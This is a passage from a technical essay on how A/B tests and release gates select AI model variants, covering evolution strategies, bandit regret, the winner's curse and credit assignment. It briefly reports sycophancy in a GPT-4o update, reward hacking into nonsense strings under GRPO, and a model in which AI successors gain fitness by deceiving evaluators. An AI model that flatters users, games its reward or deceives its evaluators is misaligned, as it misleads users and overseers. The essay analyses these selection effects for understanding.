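This is REINFORCE with whole models as the actions. The policy is the Gaussian distribution, centred on θ, that the copies are drawn from. The gradient of a copy's log-probability with respect to θ is ε/σ, which REINFORCE multiplies by the reward. Averaged over the Gaussian, this product is the exact gradient of the expected score, and the expected score is a smoothed version of R. Like an A/B test, the method needs only one score per model, without a record of which word of which answer earned it.

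Earlier work on neural networks had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models with up to 14 billion weights, using a population of 30. The main test was Countdown, in which the model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best of five policy gradient baselines reached 43.8%. The 7-billion-weight version went from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best baseline reached 57.5%. The evolution strategy used the same settings throughout, whereas the settings for each baseline were tuned separately.

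On standard mathematics benchmarks, the evolution strategy was only competitive with reinforcement learning. It raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5% and a 3-billion-weight model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, but neither result had a reinforcement learning baseline.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for short answers. Under GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. The evolution strategy did not produce them, even without such a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trick which works only at one exact setting of the weights scores poorly when the score is averaged over many models with slightly different weights. A company that releases the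 single best-scoring variant does not get this protection, because it does no such averaging.

The comparison with GRPO has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reran the evolution strategy on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown:

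| Model | Results from | Best policy gradient method | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

For the Llama model, the two groups nearly agree about the evolution strategy but disagree widely about the policy gradient, which suggests that the baselines are the source of the dispute, at least for this model. Both sets of results show that blind search can improve a model with a billion weights or more using only 30 random directions at a time. In the Qwen run that Abdi and colleagues followed most closely, Countdown accuracy was near its maximum after about 200 updates. With 30 copies per update, that is about 6,000 variants,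 which is far more than any company could A/B test but far fewer than 12 billion.

Abdi and colleagues also found that as that run continued, accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test not used in training, fell by about 10% from its best value. The weights had moved about a thousand times as far as under GRPO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that the weights moved only 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, and generally saw no broad loss of other abilities. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples. When Ba, Zheng and colleagues undid the many small weight changes and kept the few large ones, most of the improvement remained. This fits the idea that a few directions of weight change matter, while the weights drift randomly in directions that barely affect performance.

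In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, GRPO gained more when the model had one try at each problem, and the evolution strategy gained more when it had 16 or 32. They also found that larger models need smaller populations. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and by 0.003 for one with 3 billion, even though the larger model had six times as many dimensions to search.

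### What pretraining changes

The number of changes a blind search must try seems to depend on where it starts. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random change to a model's weights improves its score on a task. Improvements are very rare around an untrained network but common around a pretrained language model, and they become more common as models grow from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In one test, Gan and Isola made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a 7-billion-weight model, kept the best and combined their answers by vote. This matched methods that take many training steps. By contrast, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that evolution strategies need large populations for pretraining.

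It is unclear how much of this success comes from better weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and added random numbers to a model's scores for possible next words. This worked at least as well as changing the weights on most reasoning tasks, so the gains may come from varied answers, selection and voting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stricter check, with 300 random changes to each of 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the 20 best changes still helped on held-out school mathematics problems.

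Even the random changes that help are a poor way to build a product. Gan and Isola found that the changes that most improve one task tend to make the model worse at others. A company that accepted random changes based on one metric would probably damage abilities that the metric does not cover, and guardrail metrics would catch only some of the damage.

### Is a release gate REINFORCE?

Daniel Paleka treats a release gate as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 if the variant passes and 0 if it fails. For random Gaussian changes, this is exactly right. The gradient of the log-probability of a change δ is δ/σ², so with a learning rate of σ², the REINFORCE update adds δ after a pass and changes nothing after a fail, just as the gate does.

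Engineers' proposals differ from random ones because they do not average out to zero. Let m be the average proposed change, and let A be 1 if a proposal passes and 0 if it fails. When proposals scatter around m, REINFORCE reinforces only what is unusual about the successful ones, so its update is A(δ − m). A company that releases the variant installs the whole change, Aδ. The average effect of a proposal on the product is

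E[Aδ] = Cov(A, δ) + P(A = 1)·m

The covariance is the REINFORCE part. The remainder is the direction the proposer had already chosen, multiplied by the share of proposals that pass. This split resembles the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation.

Suppose a team proposes two kinds of update equally often, and both make a chatbot's answers 1 point more accurate. One also raises the share of answers that end in a follow-up question by 2 points, and the other lowers it by 2 points. Each point of accuracy or of questions adds 0.1 to the launch metric, so the first update raises the metric by 0.3 and passes the gate, while the second lowers it by 0.1 and fails. The average effect per proposal is half a point of accuracy and one point of follow-up questions. The accuracy gain comes entirely from m and would have been the same if the company had released half the updates by coin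 toss. The gate causes the whole increase in questions, because it releases only the updates that raise their share. After 20 tests, the chatbot would be asking follow-up questions in about 20 points more of its answers, even though the proposed updates, on average, didn't change that share.

So the reinforcement learning description is right only about side effects that vary from one candidate to the next. If no update had changed how often the chatbot asked questions, the gate could not have raised that rate, however much users liked being asked. If every update made the chatbot a little more flattering, flattery would increase with each release even if users were indifferent to it.

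The same equation shows why companies do not need billions of tests. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network, calculates which way to move every weight at once. Training picks one direction out of billions before a candidate reaches users, so the live test only has to show whether that direction was good. The chance that it was good need not fall as models get larger. People improve that chance by discarding weak candidates and redirecting training after a poor result. Redirecting training changes m in response to users, so the outer loop can learn a direction after all, through people's interpretation of the results.

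Progress then depends on how good the proposals are. Offline scores guided Copilot's training, but Gong and colleagues could not show that any of these scores tracked users' behaviour. If a training objective is unrelated to the launch metric, training towards it is no more likely to help users than random change. The product then improves only by selecting candidates that happen to be better, and choosing among 24 leaves little room for improvement.

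### Harris's tree of designs

If AI systems design their own successors, new variants are designed deliberately, but not by people. Harris built his model for this case. In his model, each possible program is a point on an infinite tree, with branches leading to the successors it might design. Each branch has a fixed probability, and no path returns to an earlier program. People control only fitness, the amount of computing resources they give to a program's descendants. A designed successor may have little in common with its parent, whereas biological mutations are small and roughly reversible.

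In this model, fitness need not rise. In Harris's counterexample, the tree has a single path: each program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than the program that designed it. There are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall to zero. Even on a tree with many branches, the fittest program today may lose in the long run, because the outcome depends on the growth rate of each program's whole line of descendants. A mediocre program can therefore displace an excellent one if it designs much better successors.

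Two assumptions together rule out decline. The first is that no reachable program has a fitness above some finite value f*. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has a probability of at least η, a fixed number above zero, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

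The proof compares growth rates. Let f* = 2 and η = 0.1. An unlocked program of fitness 2 has two offspring per generation, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies, so at most 1.8 are unlocked. A locked line of fitness 1.95 grows by a factor of 1.95 each generation. Locked lines above 1.9 therefore outgrow everything else, and the same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

Both assumptions matter. Harris also considers a weaker condition, that each program has probability at least η of producing some successor no less fit than itself. The successor need not be a copy, and its own descendants may be worse, so average fitness can oscillate forever. If fitness has no upper bound, even locking is not enough, because a new program can be so fit that it swamps all the older locked copies while most of its own offspring are useless.

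A company that keeps its current model until a candidate beats it has something like a locked copy. If measurement were exact, this alone would stop the launch metric from falling. With noisy measurement, a worse model sometimes wins and becomes the baseline, and somebody has to notice and restore the old one. Harris's result shows convergence only to f*, the best fitness that the designers would ever reach, which may be far below what is possible. Fitness in his model can also include success at deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. The tree leaves out designs that merge several earlier programs.

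### Automated proposals

Commercial products now automate much of this cycle. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The service's documentation page *A/B testing* describes a three-stage improvement loop that generates a recommendation, checks it offline on a batch of cases, and then runs an A/B test on live traffic.

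A variant can be as small as a new system prompt, a different tool description or another underlying model. Both variants then run on the same deployed agent with different settings. Changes to the agent's code or framework need two separate deployments. The service assigns each session to a variant and keeps it there. Automatic evaluators score the sessions, and the service reports each variant's average score, a confidence interval and a p-value, and flags p-values below 0.05. The operator then stops the test and writes the rule that sends traffic to the winner.

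So in the procedure that AWS documents, a person still makes the final switch. But the reward has changed along with the proposer. The launch metric is an evaluator's score for one session, and whether the user comes back next week counts only if the operator measures that separately. Proposals are also much easier to produce because a new system prompt needs no training run, so the number of live tests is limited mainly by traffic. More tests give the gate more chances to select side effects like those in the follow-up question example, provided that the proposed prompts differ in those side effects and the tests are precise enough to detect the differences.

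## What an experiment learns and what it costs: exploration, noise and strength of selection

When new variants cost almost nothing to produce, the number of users limits how many a company can test. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users return the following week, and the company wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. A common rule gives the number of users that each variant needs:

n = 16σ²/δ²

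δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and σ² is the variance of the metric between users. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 here. The rule gives 16 × 0.16/0.005² = 102,400 users per variant.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the factor of 16 from the test's significance threshold and its chance of detecting a real effect. The difference between the averages of two groups of n users has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A conventional test counts a difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the variants are equally good. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, a real effect δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and the 15.7 is rounded up to 16.

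If the new variant is worse by half a point, about 512 of the 102,400 people who get it will not return when they otherwise would have. If it is better by half a point, the company loses about as many returning users among the people who keep the old version. This loss, nδ, equals 16σ²/δ, so it grows as the effect shrinks. It is 256 returning users for a test that can detect a full point and 1,024 for one that can detect a quarter of a point, which needs sixteen times as many people.

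### Regret

Bandit researchers measure this cost as regret, the reward that a strategy loses compared with giving everyone the best variant from the start. For T users,

R(T) = Tμ* − E[Σₜ μ(Aₜ)]

where μ* is the average reward of the best variant and μ(Aₜ) is the average reward of the variant that user t gets.

An A/B test followed by a launch is an explore-then-commit strategy, in which the company splits users evenly for a while, then gives everyone the winner. The company loses some returning users during the test, because half the users get the worse variant, and it risks launching the wrong variant afterward. Suppose 10 million people will use the chatbot before the next release, one variant is better by half a point, and the company launches whichever scored higher. The company loses 512 returning users during the test. A wrong choice would lose another 49,000, but its probability is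 0.23%, so it adds about 115 on average. The total regret is about 627 returning users.

*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) derives the best fixed length for such a test when the size of the gap is known. For 10 million users, it is about 102,600 users per variant, almost the same as the rule of thumb gives. For a billion users, it is about 211,000 per variant, so the best length only about doubles when the audience grows a hundredfold.

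Many companies, however, launch a new variant only if its improvement is statistically significant. In the same test, a variant that is truly half a point better fails to reach significance 19% of the time. Keeping the old version then loses 49,000 returning users, which averages to about 9,400 across all tests of such a variant. The stricter rule makes sense if most new variants are harmful or if launches have other drawbacks. If the two variants are equally likely to be better, the rule produces far more regret than launching the higher scorer.

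### Adaptive allocation

Bandit algorithms reduce regret by shifting traffic between variants during the experiment. An upper confidence bound algorithm scores each variant by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and sends the next user to the variant with the highest score. The bonus shrinks as a variant gets more users, so variants with little data still get tried and clearly bad ones soon stop getting traffic. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each variant's true average. For every user, it draws one number from each distribution and serves the variant with the highest draw. Each variant's chance of being served therefore equals the current probability that it is the best.

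Garivier and colleagues worked out how much explore-then-commit strategies lose by comparison. They considered two variants with normally distributed rewards and measured the gap Δ in standard deviations. As T grows, the lowest achievable regret approaches a constant times log(T)/Δ, with these constants:

| | Even split for a fixed time, then commit | Even split until the evidence suffices, then commit | Adaptive throughout |
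|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known in advance | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | No suitable fixed length | 4 | 2 |

Even the best explore-then-commit strategy has twice the regret of the best adaptive strategy. When the gap is known, a fixed-length test has eight times the regret of the best adaptive strategy.

When the gap is unknown, the factor of two comes from the variance of the comparison. An even split compares two equally uncertain averages, so the variance of their difference is 2/n. An adaptive algorithm soon sends most users to the leading variant and estimates its average almost exactly. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in the other variant's average, which has variance 1/n, so half as many users need to see the worse variant. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) gets this benefit without adapting at every step. Its algorithm tests briefly, commits to the leader for long enough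 to measure it well, returns to the other variants, and then commits again. Its regret approaches the best possible rate. A company could do something similar by retesting an old version some time after a launch.

These constants apply only in the limit of many users. In the retention example, the formula for a fixed test gives a regret of about 2,060, while the direct calculation gave 627. Even 10 million users is therefore far from the limit. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues, the explore-then-commit strategy for unknown gaps did very well on short horizons, and adaptive strategies began to beat it only when TΔ² was much larger than 10. In the retention example, TΔ² reaches 10 at 64,000 users and is about 1,560 at 10 million.

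### Why companies keep fixed splits

Adaptive allocation saves little compared with the loss from launching the wrong variant. Eliminating all 627 units of regret in the example would raise the number of returning users by 0.03%, whereas launching the wrong variant would lower it by about 2.4%. In *A/B Testing*, a study of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) leave rewards during the test out of their model for this reason. They also point out that a company can often launch several successful changes, while a bandit algorithm looks for one winner.

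Adaptive allocation also makes results harder to interpret. If a variant does badly early on by chance, it gets less traffic, so there is too little later data to correct its low average. A variant that does well by chance gets more traffic, which brings its average back down towards the true value. Simple averages therefore tend to underestimate the variants that the algorithm abandons. Those variants also end up with little data on guardrail metrics, which a company may want even when one variant clearly wins on the launch metric.

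Changing conditions can mislead an adaptive test more badly. Suppose two identical variants each keep 20% of Friday's users and 30% of Saturday's, with 10,000 users each day. The algorithm splits traffic evenly on Friday but sends 90% to B on Saturday because B had a lucky start. Over both days, A keeps 1,300 of 6,000 users, or 21.7%, and B keeps 3,700 of 14,000, or 26.4%. B seems far better only because a larger share of its users came on Saturday. Comparing the variants within each day would remove the error, but a fixed split avoids it. Bing typically ran its tests for a week, and companies commonly use whole weeks because effects can vary by day.

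An adaptive algorithm also can't adjust to rewards until it receives them. If the reward is whether a user returns the following week, a one-week test will have assigned most of its traffic before the first outcomes arrive.

### People who did not choose to explore

Azevedo and colleagues note that clinical trials inspired the original bandit problem. Patients normally know they are in a trial and consent to it, but people who open a chatbot usually don't find out that a test is running or which version they have. The harms and benefits also fall on different people. In the retention example, 102,400 people get the worse version so that millions of others can avoid it.

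If a company would otherwise release a change untested, testing it first still does less harm. Releasing the worse chatbot to all 10 million users would lose 50,000 returning users instead of 512. But tests with such small losses also encourage companies to try many changes that they would never have released untested. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of how often ideas improve their target metric. The estimates were about 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 33% for Microsoft. At a rate of 10%, nine out of ten new variants give their test users no improvement on that metric.

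Regret includes only harm that the reward measures. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed good results, so giving people that model added no regret on the metrics the test used. An adaptive algorithm following those metrics would have given the model to more people during the test. Although adaptive allocation protects users from variants that score badly, it also exposes more of them to variants that score well for bad reasons.

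Experiments can also miss rare harms. If a new variant seriously harms one user in 100,000, a test with 102,400 users on that variant will produce about one case. No comparison of averages will detect it, and the company may not find out until after the launch, when the same rate would produce about 100 cases among 10 million users.

### How strongly a test selects

Suppose a company tests K candidates and releases the one with the highest score. If the candidates' true effects are normally distributed and the test measures them perfectly, the best candidate's expected lead over the average depends only on K and the standard deviation of the effects. With two candidates, the expected lead is 0.56 standard deviations.

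One can also ask how different the released variants are from the variants that the proposal process produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this as the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes each outcome. Rank the possible candidates on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a random proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of K falls below u only if all K do, which has probability uᴷ, so its density at u is the derivative of that, Kuᴷ⁻¹. Under that density, the average of ln u is −1/K. The average log density is therefore

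divergence = ln K + (K − 1)(−1/K) = ln K − (K − 1)/K

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 gives bits.

| Candidates | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Divergence in nats | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 5.22 |

Testing 100 candidates instead of 10 takes ten times the traffic but adds less than one standard deviation of improvement. If measurements are noisy, these divergences are upper limits, because the selection is based partly on luck rather than on real differences between variants.

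### The winner's curse

Noise also makes the winner look better than it is, which is called the winner's curse. A candidate usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky.

Suppose the candidates' true effects and the measurement noise are both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations τ and s. Measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²). If e is the expected lead from the table, the winner appears better than average by e√(τ² + s²), but only a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that lead is real. With four candidates and τ = s = 1%, on average the winner appears 1.46% better but is really 0.73% better.

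Researchers use the term for several quantities, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes. One is the winner's measured effect minus its own true effect, which is 0.73 points here. Another is the winner's measured effect minus the true effect of the best candidate. The best of four candidates has an average true effect of 1.03%, so this gap is 0.43 points. The remaining 0.30 points are regret, the average loss from sometimes releasing a candidate that isn't the best. A finance department estimating what a launch was worth needs the first number, while a team deciding whether to run larger tests needs the regret.

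The exaggeration builds up in reports that add together the results of successive tests, but not in the product, because each test measures the new baseline. After eight releases of the kind just described, the reports would show a total gain of 11.6% when the real gain was 5.8%. Averaging over more experiments doesn't remove the bias. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that it remains even with infinitely many experiments if each one has a limited sample.

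The usual correction is shrinkage, which multiplies each measured effect by an estimate of τ²/(τ² + s²), with τ estimated from past experiments. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (2024), Amazon economist Ryan Kessler applied it to features that met a standard launch rule in tests from 2023. The corrected total effect was 41% of the uncorrected one. One product group's total fell by 80% and another's by 42%, so uncorrected results could also lead a company to fund the wrong teams. These figures come from a statistical model that assumes true effects are normally distributed, and Kessler did not rerun the tests.

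Microsoft's data give more direct evidence. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) randomly split the users of each of 1,026 experiments into two halves. They selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half and measured the same effects in the second. The first half had systematically exaggerated the effects, more so in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. Small measured effects mostly disappeared, while the largest needed little correction.

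Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared 167 experiments with later repeats in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. The original estimates differed from the repeats by 0.128 percentage points on average. Uniform shrinkage reduced this difference to 0.112 points, and a method that shrinks large effects less reduced it to 0.101. Even a perfect correction would leave some difference, because the repeats are noisy too. Shrinkage can also guide adaptive allocation. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019), which draws on 17 Facebook experiments, found that shrinkage made sequential decisions more robust.

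Some winners have no effect on the metric. Kohavi and colleagues calculated what share of significant improvements would be false, assuming that each idea either has no effect or has one that the test detects with a given probability. If 10% of ideas really work and tests catch 80% of those, 22% of the apparent improvements are false. If tests catch only 20%, more than half are false. Releasing a false winner still changes the product in other ways, so releasing many of them makes the product drift at random.

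The winner's curse in AI releases is larger when companies rely more on test results to choose what to release. Meta deployed a chatbot version that failed to raise engagement, so not every version it deployed was selected for a high measured gain. A company that released only the best of many candidates would have more reason to suspect that luck had inflated its measured gains.

### When a few changes matter most

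The calculations with normal distributions assume that very large effects are practically impossible. Azevedo and colleagues tested this assumption on about 1,505 Bing experiments and found extremely fat tails, so very large effects were much more common than under a normal distribution. They fitted a Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. They estimated between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, which implies that true effects have infinite variance.

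How a company should use its traffic depends on how the effects of its ideas are distributed. In the retention example, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 2.6 million users per variant, while detecting one of 5 points takes only 1,024. With 5.1 million users, a company can test one idea precisely or 2,500 ideas roughly. The rough tests will mostly measure noise if nearly all ideas have small effects, but if a few have huge effects and account for most of the total gain, they will find those few.

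In the model of Azevedo and colleagues, a few large tests are best when the distribution's third moment is finite and traffic is limited, while many small tests are best when the third moment is not finite. For a t-distribution, the third moment is finite if there are more than 3 degrees of freedom. Bing gave its average test about 20 million users, which Azevedo and colleagues concluded was too many. They estimated that Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer screening ideas beforehand, and that profits would rise nearly in proportion.

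Netflix's experiments support a similar conclusion, even with normal distributions. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) found that true effects centre near zero and that, if tests and launches cost nothing, firms should test many more ideas with fewer users each and accept weaker evidence. If the average idea has an effect μ, the best rule is to launch when the measured effect exceeds −μs²/τ², where s is the standard error of the measurement and τ is the standard deviation of true effects. When μ is zero, the rule is to launch anything with a positive result. When the average idea is harmful, the threshold is higher. With μ = −0.1 points, τ = 0.3 points and s = 0.18 points, it is about 0.04 points, or a fifth of a standard error, far below the usual 1.96 standard errors.

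The advice suits AI models less well than small changes to a search page. Screening candidates offline may discard some excellent ones, but it also keeps some harmful ones away from users. Accepting weak evidence on one metric would introduce more side effects by chance. Model updates may also have a different distribution of effects. Seven of Meta's eight tested versions raised engagement, a much higher success rate than Kohavi and colleagues report, probably because each version combined months of work.

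If the effects of AI updates do have fat tails, the number of candidates matters much more than it does in the table. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the expected lead of the best one under a normal distribution, but increases it about twentyfold if the tail resembles that of a t-distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom. A product would then change mainly through a few large jumps rather than the many small steps of a policy gradient.

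### Is one bit per update weak?

Daniel Paleka's count of one bit per update is a maximum, reached only if passing and failing are equally likely. If 10% of updates pass, the average decision carries 0.47 bits. Noise reduces this further. When the noise is as large as the typical true effect, even the full measurement, not just the decision, carries only half a bit about an update's true effect.

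A year of tests therefore provides far fewer bits than a training run. A company that released the best of four candidates every week would get at most 48 bits of selection in a year. If each of the final Copilot model's 3,280 training steps had used 512 answers marked right or wrong (a modest number chosen for illustration), training could have drawn on up to 1.7 million bits. According to Kohavi and colleagues, large technology companies start more than 100 new experiment treatments every business day, or about 25,000 a year. Even at one bit each, these treatments would provide far fewer bits than that training run, and they are spread across many products.

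But information doesn't determine how far behaviour moves. If one chatbot always asks a follow-up question and another never does, a single yes-or-no decision changes the rate from 0% to 100%. When candidates vary along a normal distribution, selecting the best of K changes the average of a trait by

expected change = e × ρ × σz

where e is the lead from the table, ρ is the correlation between the trait and the measured metric, and σz is the standard deviation of the trait among the candidates. Take four candidates whose rates of asking follow-up questions have a standard deviation of 10 points, with a correlation of 0.3. The expected increase is 3.1 points per release, or 62 points after 20 releases if new candidates remain as varied and the correlation holds. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the increase after 20 releases is about 6 points. Each release involves the same 0.92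 bits in both cases.

The limit on information restricts how many behaviours the loop can control at once. For independent, normally distributed traits, each measured in standard deviations, the sum of the squared average changes cannot exceed twice the divergence in nats. Choosing the best of four can therefore move one trait by at most 1.13 standard deviations, or 100 traits by 0.11 each. A year of tests could make a chatbot ask far more questions or flatter its users far more, but could not teach it to program.

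Single releases can make large changes too. One Copilot candidate cut the model's text output by 59%, and one GPT-4o update made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. Training produced both changes, and the tests only helped decide whether they reached everyone. To find out how much its tests contribute to such changes, a company would have to measure the behaviour in both rejected and released candidates.

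## Credit assignment: which change caused the result

Measuring a behaviour in every candidate shows whether it goes along with success, but not whether it causes success. If the winning chatbot asks more follow-up questions, flatters its users more and also writes better code, the launch metric doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the win. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and defines it as learning from a finite amount of experience how much an action influenced an outcome.

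### One score for a whole variant

As in the Pong example, REINFORCE and GRPO give every step of an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites coding agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, so one wrong command on turn 3 can lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct later steps. But the model samples its responses at random, so it makes the mistake in some attempts and not in others. Over the many attempts in training, the credit for irrelevant steps roughly cancels out, while the credit for useful ones builds up.

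An A/B test of two variants yields only one difference in the launch metric, even if it covers millions of conversations. If the effects of different behaviours on that metric simply add up, GitHub Copilot's 24 tested candidates give 24 equations, which can determine the effects of at most 24 behaviours, even with perfect measurement.

A company could instead look inside the conversations and check whether users return more often after a follow-up question. Zhang proves that a company may be unable to tell from such records even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose half the users are talkative and half are in a hurry. The chatbot tells them apart using account data that the records omit, asks only the talkative users a follow-up question, and everyone returns. The records could mean that asking helps, because the talkative users would have left without the question. They could also mean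 that asking harms, because the talkative users would have returned anyway and a question would have driven the hurried users away.

Randomly assigning users to a group that always gets the question or one that never does shows whether asking it helps or harms. If asking helps, everyone in the "always" group returns and only half of the "never" group does. If it harms, the reverse happens. Both groups contain the same mix of users and use the product in the same week, so neither the type of user nor the season can explain the difference. An agent that learns from old records has no guarantee that the groups it compares are alike in these ways. An agent that samples its own actions has random variation to learn from, but each reward also reflects everything else it did in the conversation.

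However, the causal comparison applies only to the variant as a whole, because the company randomises which users get each variant but not which behaviours each variant has. If training that makes a chatbot warmer also makes it more agreeable, the two traits will rise together across candidates, and adding more users to the experiment won't separate their effects.

### Changes that help alone and harm together

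Engineers can often avoid this by testing one change at a time, but the effect of several changes together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the company in the retention example has three ideas for saving its users time.

| Shorter answers | Fewer clarifying questions | Less time spent reasoning | Users who return | Prediction from single tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 20.0% | 20.0% |
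| Yes | No | No | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 19.4% | 21.2% |

With any two of the changes, most users still get what they need. With all three, the chatbot misinterprets questions, does little reasoning, and gives brief answers. Testing each change alone covers only the first four rows, so the company would expect a gain of 1.2 points from all three but get a loss of 0.6. Even if it also tested every pair, the results would look encouraging.

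A test of the whole bundle against the old product needs about 71,000 users per variant to detect that loss. It would stop the release but wouldn't show which change was to blame. That question has no single answer here, because adding any one change to the old product gains 0.4 points, while removing any one from the bundle gains 1.2. If we blame each change for the points gained by removing it, the total is 3.6 points, six times the actual loss. Zhang points out that the credit an action gets generally depends on which alternative we compare it with.

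A factorial design gives each user one of the eight combinations at random. Half of all users get each change, so every user counts towards all three comparisons, and measuring the average effect of each change takes no more users than a single test would. In the example, that average is −0.1 points, even though each change helps alone and does harm in the bundle. To see both effects, the company needs the three-way interaction (−1.2 points here), which is the part of the bundle's result that single changes and pairs don't explain.

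Detecting a three-way interaction takes 16 times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size. With N users in total, the estimate of a change's average effect has variance 4σ²/N. The estimate of the three-way interaction adds and subtracts all eight averages, each from an eighth of the users, so its variance is 8 × 8σ²/N, or 64σ²/N. Detecting an interaction of half a point takes about 3.3 million users, compared with 204,800 for an average effect. The number of combinations also doubles with every change, reaching 1,024 for ten changes, and each combination of training changes needs its own training run.

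Many companies run factorial experiments without planning to. Microsoft usually assigns each user to several tests at once, independently and at random, so all the combinations occur. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* examined four products that each run hundreds of tests a day, and checked every pair of tests running on a single day. Three products showed no interactions. The fourth showed them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric, and none of these interactions significantly changed the direction of a test's effect.

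That result may not carry over to model updates. A new ranking and a new layout alter different parts of a page, whereas changes to a model's training or prompt all affect the same answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to its coding agent's system prompt in April 2026 to keep responses short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but combined with other prompt changes, the line made the agent worse at coding. Engineers discovered this by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Two other changes had caused separate problems on different dates and for different users, so the complaints looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. OpenAI suspects that several changes to GPT-4o, each beneficial on its own, together made the April 2025 update sycophantic.

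### Outcomes that arrive after the decision

Even when a company tests the right combination, it usually has to decide before it sees the outcome it cares about. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 15% of it has appeared after a week, so a one-week test needs about 45 times as many users as a test that measures the full effect.

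A common solution is a surrogate, a short-term measurement that stands in for the long-term outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many such measurements into a surrogate index. Let S be a user's short-term behaviour, X what the company knew about the user beforehand, and Y the long-term outcome. From older data, the company estimates

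μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

and then compares the average of μ between the variants. Suppose that 60% of past users who were active on at least five days of their first week were still active six months later, compared with 30% of those active on one to four days. If a new variant moves 2% of users from the less active group to the more active one, the predicted long-term gain is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 points.

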